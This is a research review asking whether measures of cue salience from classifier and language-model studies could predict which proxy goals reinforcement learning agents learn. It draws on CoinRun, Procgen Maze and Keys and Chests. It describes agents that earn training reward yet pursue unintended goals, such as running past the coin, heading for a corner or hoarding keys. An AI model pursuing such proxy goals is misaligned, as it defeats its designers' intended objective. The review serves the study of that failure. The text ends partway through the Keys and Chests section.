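# Do findings on cue salience predict the proxy goals of reinforcement learning agents?

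## What is being asked, and what would count as a prediction?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward for some outcomes, and adjusts itself to receive more. It can earn nearly all the available reward in training and still learn to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent received a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and no other reward. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

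The agent could have learned "get the coin", "go right" or "go to the end wall", since all three earn the same reward in training. Each goal rests on a different cue, which is any property of what the agent observes that could guide its output, such as a shape, a colour or a position. These cues have the same predictivity, meaning that they indicate the reward equally reliably in training. Research on image classifiers, programs that assign labels to pictures, has found that a classifier tends to rely on the cue that is easiest to extract, even when another is just as reliable. A cue's salience is how readily a learner comes to use it, apart from its predictivity. If salience works the same way in agents, someone could measure it beforehand and predict where the agent will run once the coin is moved. Whether anyone has done this depends a good deal on what counts as a prediction.

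### How the agent learns

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, or into probabilities over actions. In CoinRun the policy is a neural network that takes in the pixels of the screen. An episode is one run of the task from a starting state to a final one, here a single level. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

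Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works an example with γ = 0.99: a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and as 0.84 after 17. Training therefore favours quick routes. A policy that heads right without ever looking for the coin loses nothing by it, so long as the coin is always at the right.

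Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between running the current policy to collect a batch of experience and adjusting the network on that batch. A clipping rule keeps the adjustments small. In the CoinRun experiments, this rule removed any further gain from moving an action's probability more than 20 per cent from its old value. The network has two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the expected return from the current state. PPO makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the critic's estimate.

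Two features of this set-up matter for forecasting. First, each batch is on-policy data, meaning experience that the current policy gathered, so the data change as the agent changes, unlike a fixed set of labelled pictures. Second, the actor and the critic can come to depend on different cues, as they did in CoinRun, so a forecast of where the agent will go has to be about the actor.

### Goal misgeneralization

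Langosco and colleagues call the reward function used in training, R, the intended objective, and the reward function that the agent appears to optimize in a new environment, R′, its behavioural objective. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward under R in the new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize an R′ that differs from R. In terms of goals, the intended goal is what the designer wants and what training rewards. A proxy goal is a different goal whose pursuit earns high reward in training because it coincides with the intended goal there.

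The word "appears" needs some backing, since almost any behaviour can be described as the pursuit of something. Langosco and colleagues borrowed a test from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018). *Agents and Devices* compares two ways of describing a system: as a device, by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by a goal that its actions serve. Newton's laws predict the path of a falling stone better than a supposed wish to reach the ground, because the wish doesn't explain why the path curves. A network that plays Go is better described as an agent, because "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot, while the network's weights are a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are about equally simple.

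The agent mixture is calculated by working out how probable the observed path would be for an agent pursuing each possible goal, then averaging these probabilities, weighted by how plausible each goal was beforehand. The device mixture is the same kind of average over possible input-output rules. A case counts as goal misgeneralization if the reward is low and the observed paths are, on average, more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture.

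Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a 20-by-20 grid, using paths generated by rule rather than by a trained network. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that paths running straight to the goal's former location came from an agent, and the same probability for paths of a policy that found the goal wherever it was. The probability was 0.067 for paths imitating a policy with one memorized route, which wandered at random until it happened on that route. This is only a sanity check, and they acknowledge that the computation becomes intractable in large environments. For CoinRun, they proposed a proxy goal that fitted the behaviour, but needed a further experiment to favour "move right" over "move to the wall".

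The definition also sets no threshold for "low reward". In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose using the value that results if nobody deploys an agent as the baseline. By this measure, the agent that skips the coin is useless but does no harm, since an uncollected coin gives a reward of 0 whether or not an agent is deployed.

Goal misgeneralization differs from a loss of capability. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difference with an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck in one spot. When they paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it steered skilfully round the obstacles and followed the partner, accumulating negative reward. Only in the second case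 was the agent competently pursuing a goal. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), the difference matters in practice because a planning agent with a better model of its surroundings is less clumsy, but also pursues a wrong goal more competently.

Unlike Langosco and colleagues, Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little further tuning would get it there. Suppose a coin is so faint that the network never learned to detect it, and the agent runs right. Langosco and colleagues would count this as pursuing a proxy goal, but under Shah and colleagues' definition the agent may lack a capability. This matters for experiments on salience, because making the intended cue steadily harder to see will at some point turn a proxy-goal failure into a capability failure.

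A badly specified reward is also a separate problem. In CoinRun the agent receives the reward if and only if it collects the coin, so the designers specified the task correctly, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out. An agent that misgeneralizes scores badly on the reward used to train it, whereas an agent with a badly specified reward scores well but produces a result its designers dislike. Both faults can occur in one system.

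### Why the training data leave the goal open

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. They took procedures from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, and varied only arbitrary choices such as the seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, including the initial weights. The resulting models performed similarly on ordinary tests but differently on tests designed to probe what they had learned, which showed that models trained identically except for the seed could learn different shortcuts.

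If the random seed determines which solution the agent learns, the best possible forecast is a probability, for example that seven runs in ten will go right. If the learner's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) determine it, repeated runs will agree and a definite forecast is possible. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across several seeds, which points to inductive biases but does not show which ones.

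The competing goals also don't have to fit the training data perfectly. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world where collecting apples earned reward, touching monsters lost it, and shields gave no reward but destroyed monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for almost all of that time. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. Its training experience included evidence that shields have no value in themselves, but a policy that overvalued them still performed well enough to be learned.

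### The conjecture of 2022

According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires a training environment diverse enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not later. Both conditions are easy to meet, so they think that whether goal misgeneralization occurs depends mostly on the inductive biases. They conjectured that learned proxies will tend to be easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they use features that are simpler or that the model's biases favour, or because they are denser, so that an agent pursuing them would succeed more often. They compare this to evolution, which selects for reproductive fitness and produced humans who care about food and love.

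The conjecture is sensible, but it includes no measure of how easy a proxy is to learn. The paper's evidence that moving right in CoinRun "appears to be easier for the agent to learn" is that the agent learned it. Calling a proxy "favoured by the inductive biases" is circular in the same way, unless someone can establish what the biases favour without looking at the result. The conjecture also provides no way to weigh simplicity against density, so it makes no prediction when one proxy is simpler and another is denser.

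Density is also hard to define. In another game from Langosco and colleagues, the agent was rewarded for opening chests and learned to hoard keys. They suggest that collecting keys is the less sparse of the two goals. But each opening uses up one key, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so an episode in which every key gets used has as many pick-ups as openings. Pick-ups outnumber openings only for an agent that often fails to reach a chest after picking up a key. The density of a proxy therefore depends on how good the agent is when the events are counted, which the paper does not specify.

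A forum post of the same year, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, asks whether anyone could have predicted the CoinRun result. Its two writers guess that agents learn the simplest goal. A goal that takes fewer of the network's parameters to encode leaves more of them free, so a larger region of possible networks pursues it, and training is more likely to land in a larger region. They compare "pick up coin and go to end of level" with "go to the end of the level", which is too easy a comparison because the longer goal contains the shorter one. Between "go to the coin" and "go to the end", the argument makes no prediction without some way of counting parameters. A commenter objected that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than the size of the region, and that this could favour a different cue. The writers ran no experiments. Langosco and colleagues list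 the question of which proxies agents are most likely to learn as future work.

### Three grades of claim

Much of the confusion on this subject comes from treating three claims of very different strength as one. The weakest is an explanation after the fact, as when someone sees the agent run right and says that direction is an easier cue to learn than a coin. This may well be true, but the agent's behavior could not have counted against it. If the agent had gone for the coin, the same person could have said that a bright, round object stands out against the background.

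A fitted forecast can fail when it is tested on agents that played no part in the fitting. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and recorded which of two objects each agent preferred. They then fitted one shared set of weights to these preferences, including salience weights for how strongly each colour and shape drives learning. They tested the fit on held-out training regimes, against a baseline that gave every outcome the same probability. But the salience weights come from the choices of many agents already trained in such mazes, so there are none for a new game with new cues.

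An advance prediction has to meet a stricter standard. The forecaster must make it before any reinforcement learning on the task begins, using something measurable at that point, such as how quickly a classifier learns to detect each cue in screenshots of the game. The prediction must also say which goal the agent will learn, as in "with the coin in mid-level, the agent will run on to the right-hand end." "The agent will learn something simple" is too vague to qualify. Along with the forecast, the forecaster must fix a list of candidate goals and a conflict test, in which cues that went together in training point to different places.

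The prediction must also be tested on agents whose results were not used to make it or to choose the measure of salience. A researcher who tries five measures on known results and keeps the one that agrees has partly fitted the prediction to those results, even without estimating any weights. The chosen measure must then be tested on new cases.

Finally, the prediction has to beat simple baselines. One is a random pick among the candidates. Fixed rules such as "position beats appearance" or "whatever won in the last game wins again" are harder to beat. They don't measure salience, but they could score well if published cases resemble one another. The number of separate tasks matters more than the number of runs. If all ten seeds of one game go the same way, a random guess between two candidates has a 1 in 2 chance of being right about all ten. Across five independent games with two candidates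 each, the chance of guessing every game correctly is 1 in 32.

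## What did the work on classifiers find, and how did it measure salience?

Like the CoinRun agent, an image classifier can be trained on data in which two cues always go together, and it can then use either one to get every training label right. Classifiers are much easier to experiment on because the researcher chooses the pictures and can set exactly how often each cue agrees with the label.

### When the cues are equally reliable

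Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained deep neural networks (DNNs, networks with several layers) on four equally predictive cues. Each training picture showed a simple shape on a black background, and its colour, size, shape and orientation all indicated the same one of three labels. The conflict test used pictures that combined these properties in every possible way. A network that relies on size might give a small blue triangle label 1, while one that relies on shape gives it label 2 and one that relies on colour gives it label 3. For each cue, the researchers counted how often a network gave the label that cue implied. A network that uses only colour scores 100 per cent on colour and 33.3 per cent on every other cue, because the other cues agree with colour a third of the time by chance.

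The researchers trained a plain feedforward network, a convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, ten times each from different initial weights. Colour was the dominant cue in all three, with scores near 100 per cent. ResNet20 also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers excluded colour, size became the dominant cue. The initial weights made little difference, so a forecaster could have predicted a single dominant cue here rather than assigned probabilities to several.

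The results were less clear for photographs of faces, where the competing cues were age, gender and ethnicity. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no cue dominated. None of the three explained the networks' perfect scores on pictures where the cues agreed, and Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks were also using an unlabelled cue. This is a concern for forecasting a proxy goal from a fixed list of candidates, because the agent may learn a goal that is not on the list.

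To explain why colour won, they estimated how complex each cue is. They shrank ResNet20 and looked for the smallest version that could memorize the labels with less than 1 per cent error. Colour took 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation defeated even their largest version, which had 273,000. The order matches the order in which the full ResNet20 used the cues. Their explanation is that simple functions take up far more of the space of possible weights. If K(f) is the length of the shortest description of a function f, the probability that randomly chosen weights produce f is at most roughly

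2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b are constants that don't depend on f. The forum post on CoinRun made much the same argument for agents, but had no way of counting parameters. Scimeca and colleagues did count them.

Still, this ranking covers only four cues in one set of artificial pictures. Another measure, how far a trained network's weights could be disturbed before retraining led it to a different cue, put shape ahead of size. The ranking must also depend on the values chosen for each cue. Three nearly identical shades of blue would presumably be harder to learn than three very different sizes, so it is not safe to conclude that colour is generally easier to learn than size.

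*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier result that comes closer to predicting which feature a network will represent. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on pairs of equally predictive image features. The networks typically came to represent whichever feature a linear readout could recover better before training.

### When an easy cue beats a more reliable one

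Experiments with equally predictive cues can't show how much predictivity a network will give up for a cue that is easier to extract. Hermann and colleagues therefore built artificial data in which they could set the predictivity and availability of two cues separately. They use "availability" to mean the ease of extraction that makes a model rely on a cue more than its predictivity warrants. They call the more available, less predictive cue the shortcut and the other the core.

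Each example has a label y, which is −1 or +1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core. Each number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +μ for one label and −μ for the other, and its sign serves as a guess at the label. The cue's predictivity, ρ, is the probability that this guess is right:

ρ = Pr(sign(z) = y)

Moving the two curves further apart raises the predictivity, and a μ of about 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9. In the experiments, the core feature's predictivity stayed at 0.9, while the shortcut's varied up to that level.

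The network never receives the two hidden numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions and α_s and α_c set how strongly each cue comes through. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more prominent in the input without adding any information about the label. In a separate experiment, they made the core harder to recover by passing it through several layers of a random network, and this also increased reliance on the shortcut.

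Some use of the shortcut is perfectly rational, because two imperfect cues together can predict the label better than one. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, and the correlation of 0.6 that they set between the cues within each class, the best linear rule works out to give the shortcut about 0.4 times the core's weight. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with an optimal classifier, which they found by linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for drawing the best straight boundary between two such groups. They tested both on 900 points that covered the combinations of z_s and z_c evenly, including those where the two cues disagree. Reliance is the agreement with a shortcut-only rule minus the agreement with a core-only rule, on a scale from −1 to +1. The shortcut bias is then

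bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

The networks had eight layers and were trained on 3,200 examples, with results averaged over ten runs. When both cues had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on the shortcut even when it was the less predictive cue. One network that the paper plots against the optimal boundary had a bias of 0.53. When the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core and predictivity was 0.85, deeper networks showed more bias. Linear networks showed relatively little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

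They also derived a rule for a very wide two-layer network with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and block negative ones. The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product αμ, where α is the cue's amplification and μ is the separation between the classes. If two cues are equally predictive, the network is always more sensitive to the more available one. The derivation assumes a very small spread within each class and replaces the network's exact mathematics with a quadratic approximation, so I would not rely much on the rule's precise form. But the rule puts ease and reliability on a common scale, whereas Langosco and colleagues' conjecture about proxy goals gave no way to weigh simplicity against density.

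The same thing happened with pictures. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square, used the colour of each to represent one of the two hidden numbers, and made the circle up to five times as large in area. ResNet18, a convolutional network, relied more on the circle as it grew. At four times the area, the network was biased towards the circle even when the circle was less predictive.

Their test on more natural images used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99, varied the background's, and trained ResNet18 on 1,200 images. They tested it on 1,000 congruent images, where the bird and the background support the same label, and 1,000 incongruent ones, where they support opposite labels. As the background became more predictive in training,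 accuracy rose on the congruent images and fell on the incongruent ones, and both changes were much larger than for an optimal classifier.

Hermann and colleagues conclude that the background is more available than the bird. On this evidence alone, that explains the result only after the fact, because the only sign of the background's availability is that the network over-used it. In a more convincing experiment, they listed properties that might make a background easy to use, changed them one at a time, and ran at least 500 training runs for each kind of change. Accuracy on incongruent images rose when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or turned the background grey. These results could have gone the other way, and they support predictions about which way reliance will shift. That is weaker than predicting which cue the network will rely on more.

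### Measuring extractability before training

The best example to follow for predicting in advance comes from work on language rather than vision. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, studied language models that developers first train on general text and then fine-tune (train further) on a specific task. Researchers had found plenty of information about linguistic structure in the models' internal representations, but tests of the models' behaviour after fine-tuning seemed to contradict this. Lovering and colleagues proposed that a model can represent a feature and still rely on another that is easier to extract.

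Lovering and colleagues measured the extractability of features in the model before fine-tuning and found that models tended to generalize by the more extractable feature. Suppose a task depends on who did what to whom, but the presence of a particular word usually predicts the answer. If the model can extract the roles as easily as the word, they suggest, it may need little or no explicit signal in fine-tuning to favor a rule based on the roles. If the roles are much harder to extract, it will presumably need more.

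The measurement uses a probe, a small classifier that someone trains to read one feature from the model's internal representation. The probe's final accuracy is a poor guide, because probes can memorize their training data, as *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) points out. The usual remedy is to measure code length. Imagine sending the labels of n examples, one at a time, to someone who already has the inputs. Before each label goes out, you train the probe on the labels sent so far and use its prediction to encode the next one. The total cost in bits is

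L = −Σ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i − 1 examples. In practice, researchers retrain the probe at a handful of increasing dataset sizes, because retraining for every example would take too long.

A made-up example shows what this measures beyond accuracy. With two equally common labels, encoding each label takes 1 bit if the probe is guessing, and about 0.15 bits if the probe gives the right label a probability of 0.9. Over 1,000 labels, a probe that reaches this level after 100 examples produces a code of about 237 bits, while one that needs 500 examples produces a code of about 576 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the first probe's feature is much more extractable.

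The probe also has to isolate the feature being measured. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) follows Lovering and colleagues' procedure. To measure the target feature, the experimenter trains the probe to tell examples that contain only the spurious feature from examples that contain both. Both groups contain the spurious feature, so only the target can separate them. To measure the spurious feature, the experimenter compares examples that contain it alone with examples that contain neither feature. Across six sentiment tasks with the language model GPT-2, the spurious feature's code length ranged from 0.19 to 5.64 times the target's. The spurious feature was therefore much easier to extract in some tasks and much harder in others, which is the kind of variation a test of forecasts needs.

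Other work has found a similar link between extractability and reliance. *MultiContrievers* (2024) cites research from 2022 in which the extractability of gender in language models predicted gender bias, both in working out whom a pronoun refers to and in classifying biographies. But Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown the relationship to be causal. That would require changing a feature's extractability before fine-tuning, perhaps through an intermediate round of training, as they suggest, and seeing whether reliance follows. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) also notes that the measure doesn't extend straightforwardly to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning.

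### How the amount of data changes the winner

A salience ranking on its own makes the same forecast however much data the learner sees. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that this is wrong whenever the cues differ in predictivity. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. For a network that uses a given cue, the description has a fixed part, L, the bits needed to describe the network's rule, and a part that grows with the number of examples N:

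total cost = L + N × d

where d is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule costs because it predicts imperfectly. A simple, unreliable cue has a small L and a large d, so it wins when data are scarce. A complex, reliable cue wins once N passes the point where the two totals are equal:

N* = (L_complex − L_simple) / (d_simple − d_complex)

The test of this used handwritten digits, and the networks had to say whether each digit was 5 or more. In one version the digit's shape determined the label completely and its colour agreed with the label 75 per cent of the time. Using colour alone, each label takes about 0.81 bits to encode. If the rule for shape took 300 more bits to describe than the rule for colour (my figure, for illustration), the switch from colour to shape would come at about 370 examples. The networks did start with colour and move to shape as the training set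 grew.

More data can also have the opposite effect. In another version, shape predicted the label correctly only 85 per cent of the time, and the last column of pixels carried one of 100 patterns. Each pattern indicated which of two rules linked colour to label in that picture, so a network that memorized the patterns could do better than one that used shape. The networks used shape when they had a moderate amount of data, but switched to the memorized patterns when they had a lot, a strategy that would fail in a new setting with new patterns.

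The method for estimating L is directly relevant to forecasting. For each cue, Marty and colleagues shuffled the other cues so that they carried no information, trained new networks on increasingly large samples, and added up the extra prediction error before the networks settled. By this measure, a cue is simple if a network learns it from few examples. Across the settings they tried, the switch points implied by these estimates had a correlation of 0.976 with those of networks trained on all the cues together.

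I find this the most impressive quantitative result here, because no part of the theory was fitted to the networks whose switches it predicted. But all the tests used variants of one digit task and small networks with two hidden layers. The theory also assumes that a network uses one cue or the other, whereas real networks shifted gradually and used a mixture of both around the switch point.

When the cues predict the reward equally well in training, as in CoinRun, the fraction's denominator is zero. No amount of data would then make the learner switch cues, so its behavior should follow the simpler one throughout. If one cue is even slightly more predictive, the forecaster has to state how much data the learner will get.

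### Comparing the measures

The table compares three ways of measuring salience. Marty and colleagues' estimate of L belongs in the first row because it measures, in bits, the time needed to learn a cue alone.

| Measure | Data it needs | What it confounds with salience |
|---|---|---|
| Time to learn the cue alone, in examples or training steps | A labelled set in which only that cue predicts the label, and new networks to train on it | Training settings such as the learning rate, and noise in the labels |
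| Probe code length | The representation the learner starts from, and labelled examples that isolate the cue | The probe's own capacity and the amount of data it gets |
| Excess reliance over an optimal classifier | Fully trained networks, test cases where the cues conflict, and a good estimate of the optimal classifier | Anything else that keeps a network from the optimum, such as too little data or an unlisted cue |

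Excess reliance is the most direct of the three measures, but it cannot forecast the case it is measured on, because it measures the outcome being forecast. It is best used to check forecasts from the other two. Learning time and code length are available beforehand, but they treat each cue in isolation, so they can miss gradient starvation, in which an easy feature suppresses the learning of a harder one. Code length also describes the representation at the start, which further training may change.

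A newer measure tries to get at availability in ordinary image collections, where nobody can turn an amplification dial. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a table K that records how much a small training step on one example moves the network's output on another. Some patterns of labels line up with the kernel's largest eigenvalues, and a network learns these fastest. If g is the list of labels that a cue would assign to the examples, the cue's availability is

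A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

where ‖g‖ and ‖K‖ are the overall sizes of the list and the table. In a dataset of digits with a small patch in the corner, availability rose as the patch grew from 1 by 1 to 7 by 7 pixels, which agrees with Hermann and colleagues' results on size. In Waterbirds and a set of celebrity faces, labels based on the shortcut had higher availability than the true labels.

The evidence from these photographs is weaker than it first appears. Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels based on what a trained network predicted on the test images, so this is again an explanation after the fact. The gap in Waterbirds was also small, averaging 0.0153 over five runs with the standard training loss, and the reported variation was 0.045.

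In their own checks, measured availability rose when they made the shortcut agree with the true label more often. This undermines the separation Hermann and colleagues made between availability and predictivity. A high availability score may partly reflect predictivity, in which case adding predictivity to the forecast as a separate factor would count it twice.

Availability also failed to predict a shortcut that the network learned late. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on a version of Waterbirds with birds 40 per cent smaller. The network first classified every bird as a landbird, which was correct for most of the training images, and started to use the background only later. The background's measured availability stayed below that of the true labels throughout, yet the network's test predictions ended up closer to the background labels than to the true labels. Lim and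 colleagues suspect that predictivity explains this, since the background scored 0.95 on their measure of agreement with the true label and "always landbird" scored 0.78.

Which cue a network relies on also depends on its starting weights. On pictures of dogs and cats in which the animal's colour was a shortcut, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied on colour. One pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes dogs and cats, relied more on the kind of animal, and the availability scores reversed too. A forecaster therefore has to measure salience on the network that will be trained, with the same starting weights, because a ranking from another network may not apply.

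## Do agents learn places and directions because these are easier than the target?

In the best-known cases of goal misgeneralization, Langosco and colleagues trained agents that ran right, headed for a corner or hoarded keys, but they did not measure how easy any of these goals was for the networks to learn. Their experiments and two later studies of agents in mazes are still relevant to the question, because together they varied the training levels, the test levels and the length of training.

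### CoinRun with a few moved coins

CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a collection of simple games in which a program generates new levels. The agents trained for 200 million time steps, using a network with no memory of earlier frames. For the conflict test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random spot that the agent could reach, and the agents generally ran past it.

An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so the researchers worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible and used that as the baseline for complete indifference. Even agents that had only ever encountered coins at the far right missed the coin less often than this, so they were not wholly indifferent to it. But the gap may exaggerate how much the coin attracted them, because a run counted as goal misgeneralization only if the agent missed the coin and then reached the end. Some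 agents presumably missed the coin and died before the end, and those runs were not counted.

They also trained agents on sets of levels in which some coins were placed randomly. Moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels (about 2,000 of 100,000) greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and moving more coins reduced it further. An agent that ignores the coin loses at most 2 per cent of the available reward on such a set. After 200 million steps, the ease of going right mostly failed to outweigh this small loss, which sets a rough upper limit on its influence. By contrast, Hermann and colleagues' image classifier kept relying on a large circle even when a smaller square was more reliable.

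Marty and colleagues' rule for classifiers is consistent with both results, because classifiers come to rely on the more reliable cue only with enough data, and the CoinRun agents had a great deal of data. But we would see the same result if the agents had started going right for some reason other than ease, and training with moved coins had then corrected them.

### The wall that the agent could walk through

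Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through, to test whether it had learned to move to the wall or to move right. The agent reached this wall 114 times and carried on through it every time. This is good evidence that "move right" describes the actor, the part of the network that chooses actions, better than "move to the wall" does.

The critic estimates the expected return. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Maps of the pixels that most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and the agent then walked on into states that the critic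 rated lower.

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases. A simpler explanation may be that they learn different things. The critic estimates the expected return, which rises as the agent gets closer to the coin and has fewer dangers left to survive. It therefore needs some sign of how near the end is, and the wall provides one. The actor doesn't need this sign, because the right action is nearly always to keep going.

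The actor and the critic are small networks on top of one shared convolutional network, and they learned from the same episodes, yet they came to depend on different things. This is hard to forecast from salience alone, because probes trained on the shared network's representation would give a single ranking of cues by how easily the network can extract them. A forecast therefore also has to take into account what each output has to compute.

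### The corner of the maze

In Procgen's Maze game, the agent is a mouse and the target is a piece of cheese. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. In their Maze I experiment, Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training. When they moved it to a random square for the test, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

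The researchers then weakened the link between cheese and corner by training separate agents with the cheese placed at random within larger and larger square regions in the upper right. Agents trained with larger regions did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large, which somewhat surprised the researchers.

The mouse may have lost very little by relying on location, whereas the classifiers lost some accuracy by relying on an easy cue. In every training maze, the cheese was within a region of 5 by 5 squares at the upper right corner, so a mouse could head for that corner and look for the cheese only once it got there, with almost no loss. More training on the same mazes would not teach the mouse to ignore location, because location is useful information in them. In CoinRun, by contrast, the 2 per cent of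 coins that were moved could be anywhere in the level. How far the target is from its usual place may matter more than how often it is moved, although Langosco and colleagues did not vary both in the same game.

### When the mouse goes for the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the network trained with the 5-by-5 region more closely. They generated 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a "decision square", where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner, and had the cheese outside the upper right region.

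The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, so "it learned to go to the corner" is a poor summary of the network's behaviour. In some mazes the mouse went to neither place. The team's original forum post, also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes a maze in which the mouse was three squares from the cheese and still left for the corner. The post warns against treating the network's goals as a simple mixture of "get cheese" and "go to the top right".

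Mini and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to work out when the mouse would reach the cheese. Three distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 per cent of mazes that they had held back from the fitting, against 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese":

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese
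- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of the three distances was greater. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most, since prediction accuracy fell to 75.9 per cent without it but stayed above 81 per cent when either of the others was dropped. So the cheese attracted the mouse most strongly in mazes that resembled the training mazes, where the cheese had always been near the corner. A ranking of individual cues can't represent this, because the influence of the cheese depended on where it was.

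The straight-line distance from fork to cheese is the most interesting of the three for the salience hypothesis. If only the delay before reward mattered, the mouse's choice would depend on the number of steps alone. If the straight-line distance matters as well, the mouse is responding to how near the cheese looks in the picture, which fits Mini and colleagues' description of its pursuit of cheese as "perceptually activated".

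This is also their weakest result. The two distances from fork to cheese are strongly correlated (0.886), so their effects are hard to separate. Peli Grietzer, who did the statistics, reported in a forum post that leaving out the straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy in a second batch of 10,000 runs. He was much more confident about the number of steps, partly because the team had edited mazes by hand. When they lengthened the path to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the mouse was reliably less likely to turn towards the cheese.

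Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network. About halfway through, it produces 128 grids of numbers, called channels. By inspecting these, they found 11 that tracked the position of the cheese. They then replaced the numbers in those 11 channels with numbers from another maze. The mouse's most probable move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese somewhere else, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. They could often send the mouse to a spot they chose by raising just one of the 32,768 numbers.

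These experiments make it unlikely that this network sends the mouse to the corner because it has trouble detecting the cheese, which is one version of the salience explanation. The network's middle layers already encoded the cheese's location, and the network used that information. Edits meant to send the mouse elsewhere also worked less well for targets further from the route to the corner. Because these edits write a target's position directly into the network, trouble seeing the target can't explain why they sometimes failed. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the edits were cruder than moving the actual cheese, which steered the mouse more reliably. The edits also don't show which cue was easier at the start of training, when the network's preferences were still forming.

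Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 such networks, with regions from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15 squares. The two with the smallest regions didn't pursue cheese outside the upper right. In the other 13, Mini and colleagues found that the mouse was less likely to reach cheese far from the corner, even in the network trained with a 15-by-15 region. Each check used only about 550 mazes, but the results suggest that location keeps some influence long after the agent has learned to look for the target.

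### Keys and chests

Keys and Chests has no favoured place or direction. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Collecting the extra keys brought no reward and delayed the remaining reward.

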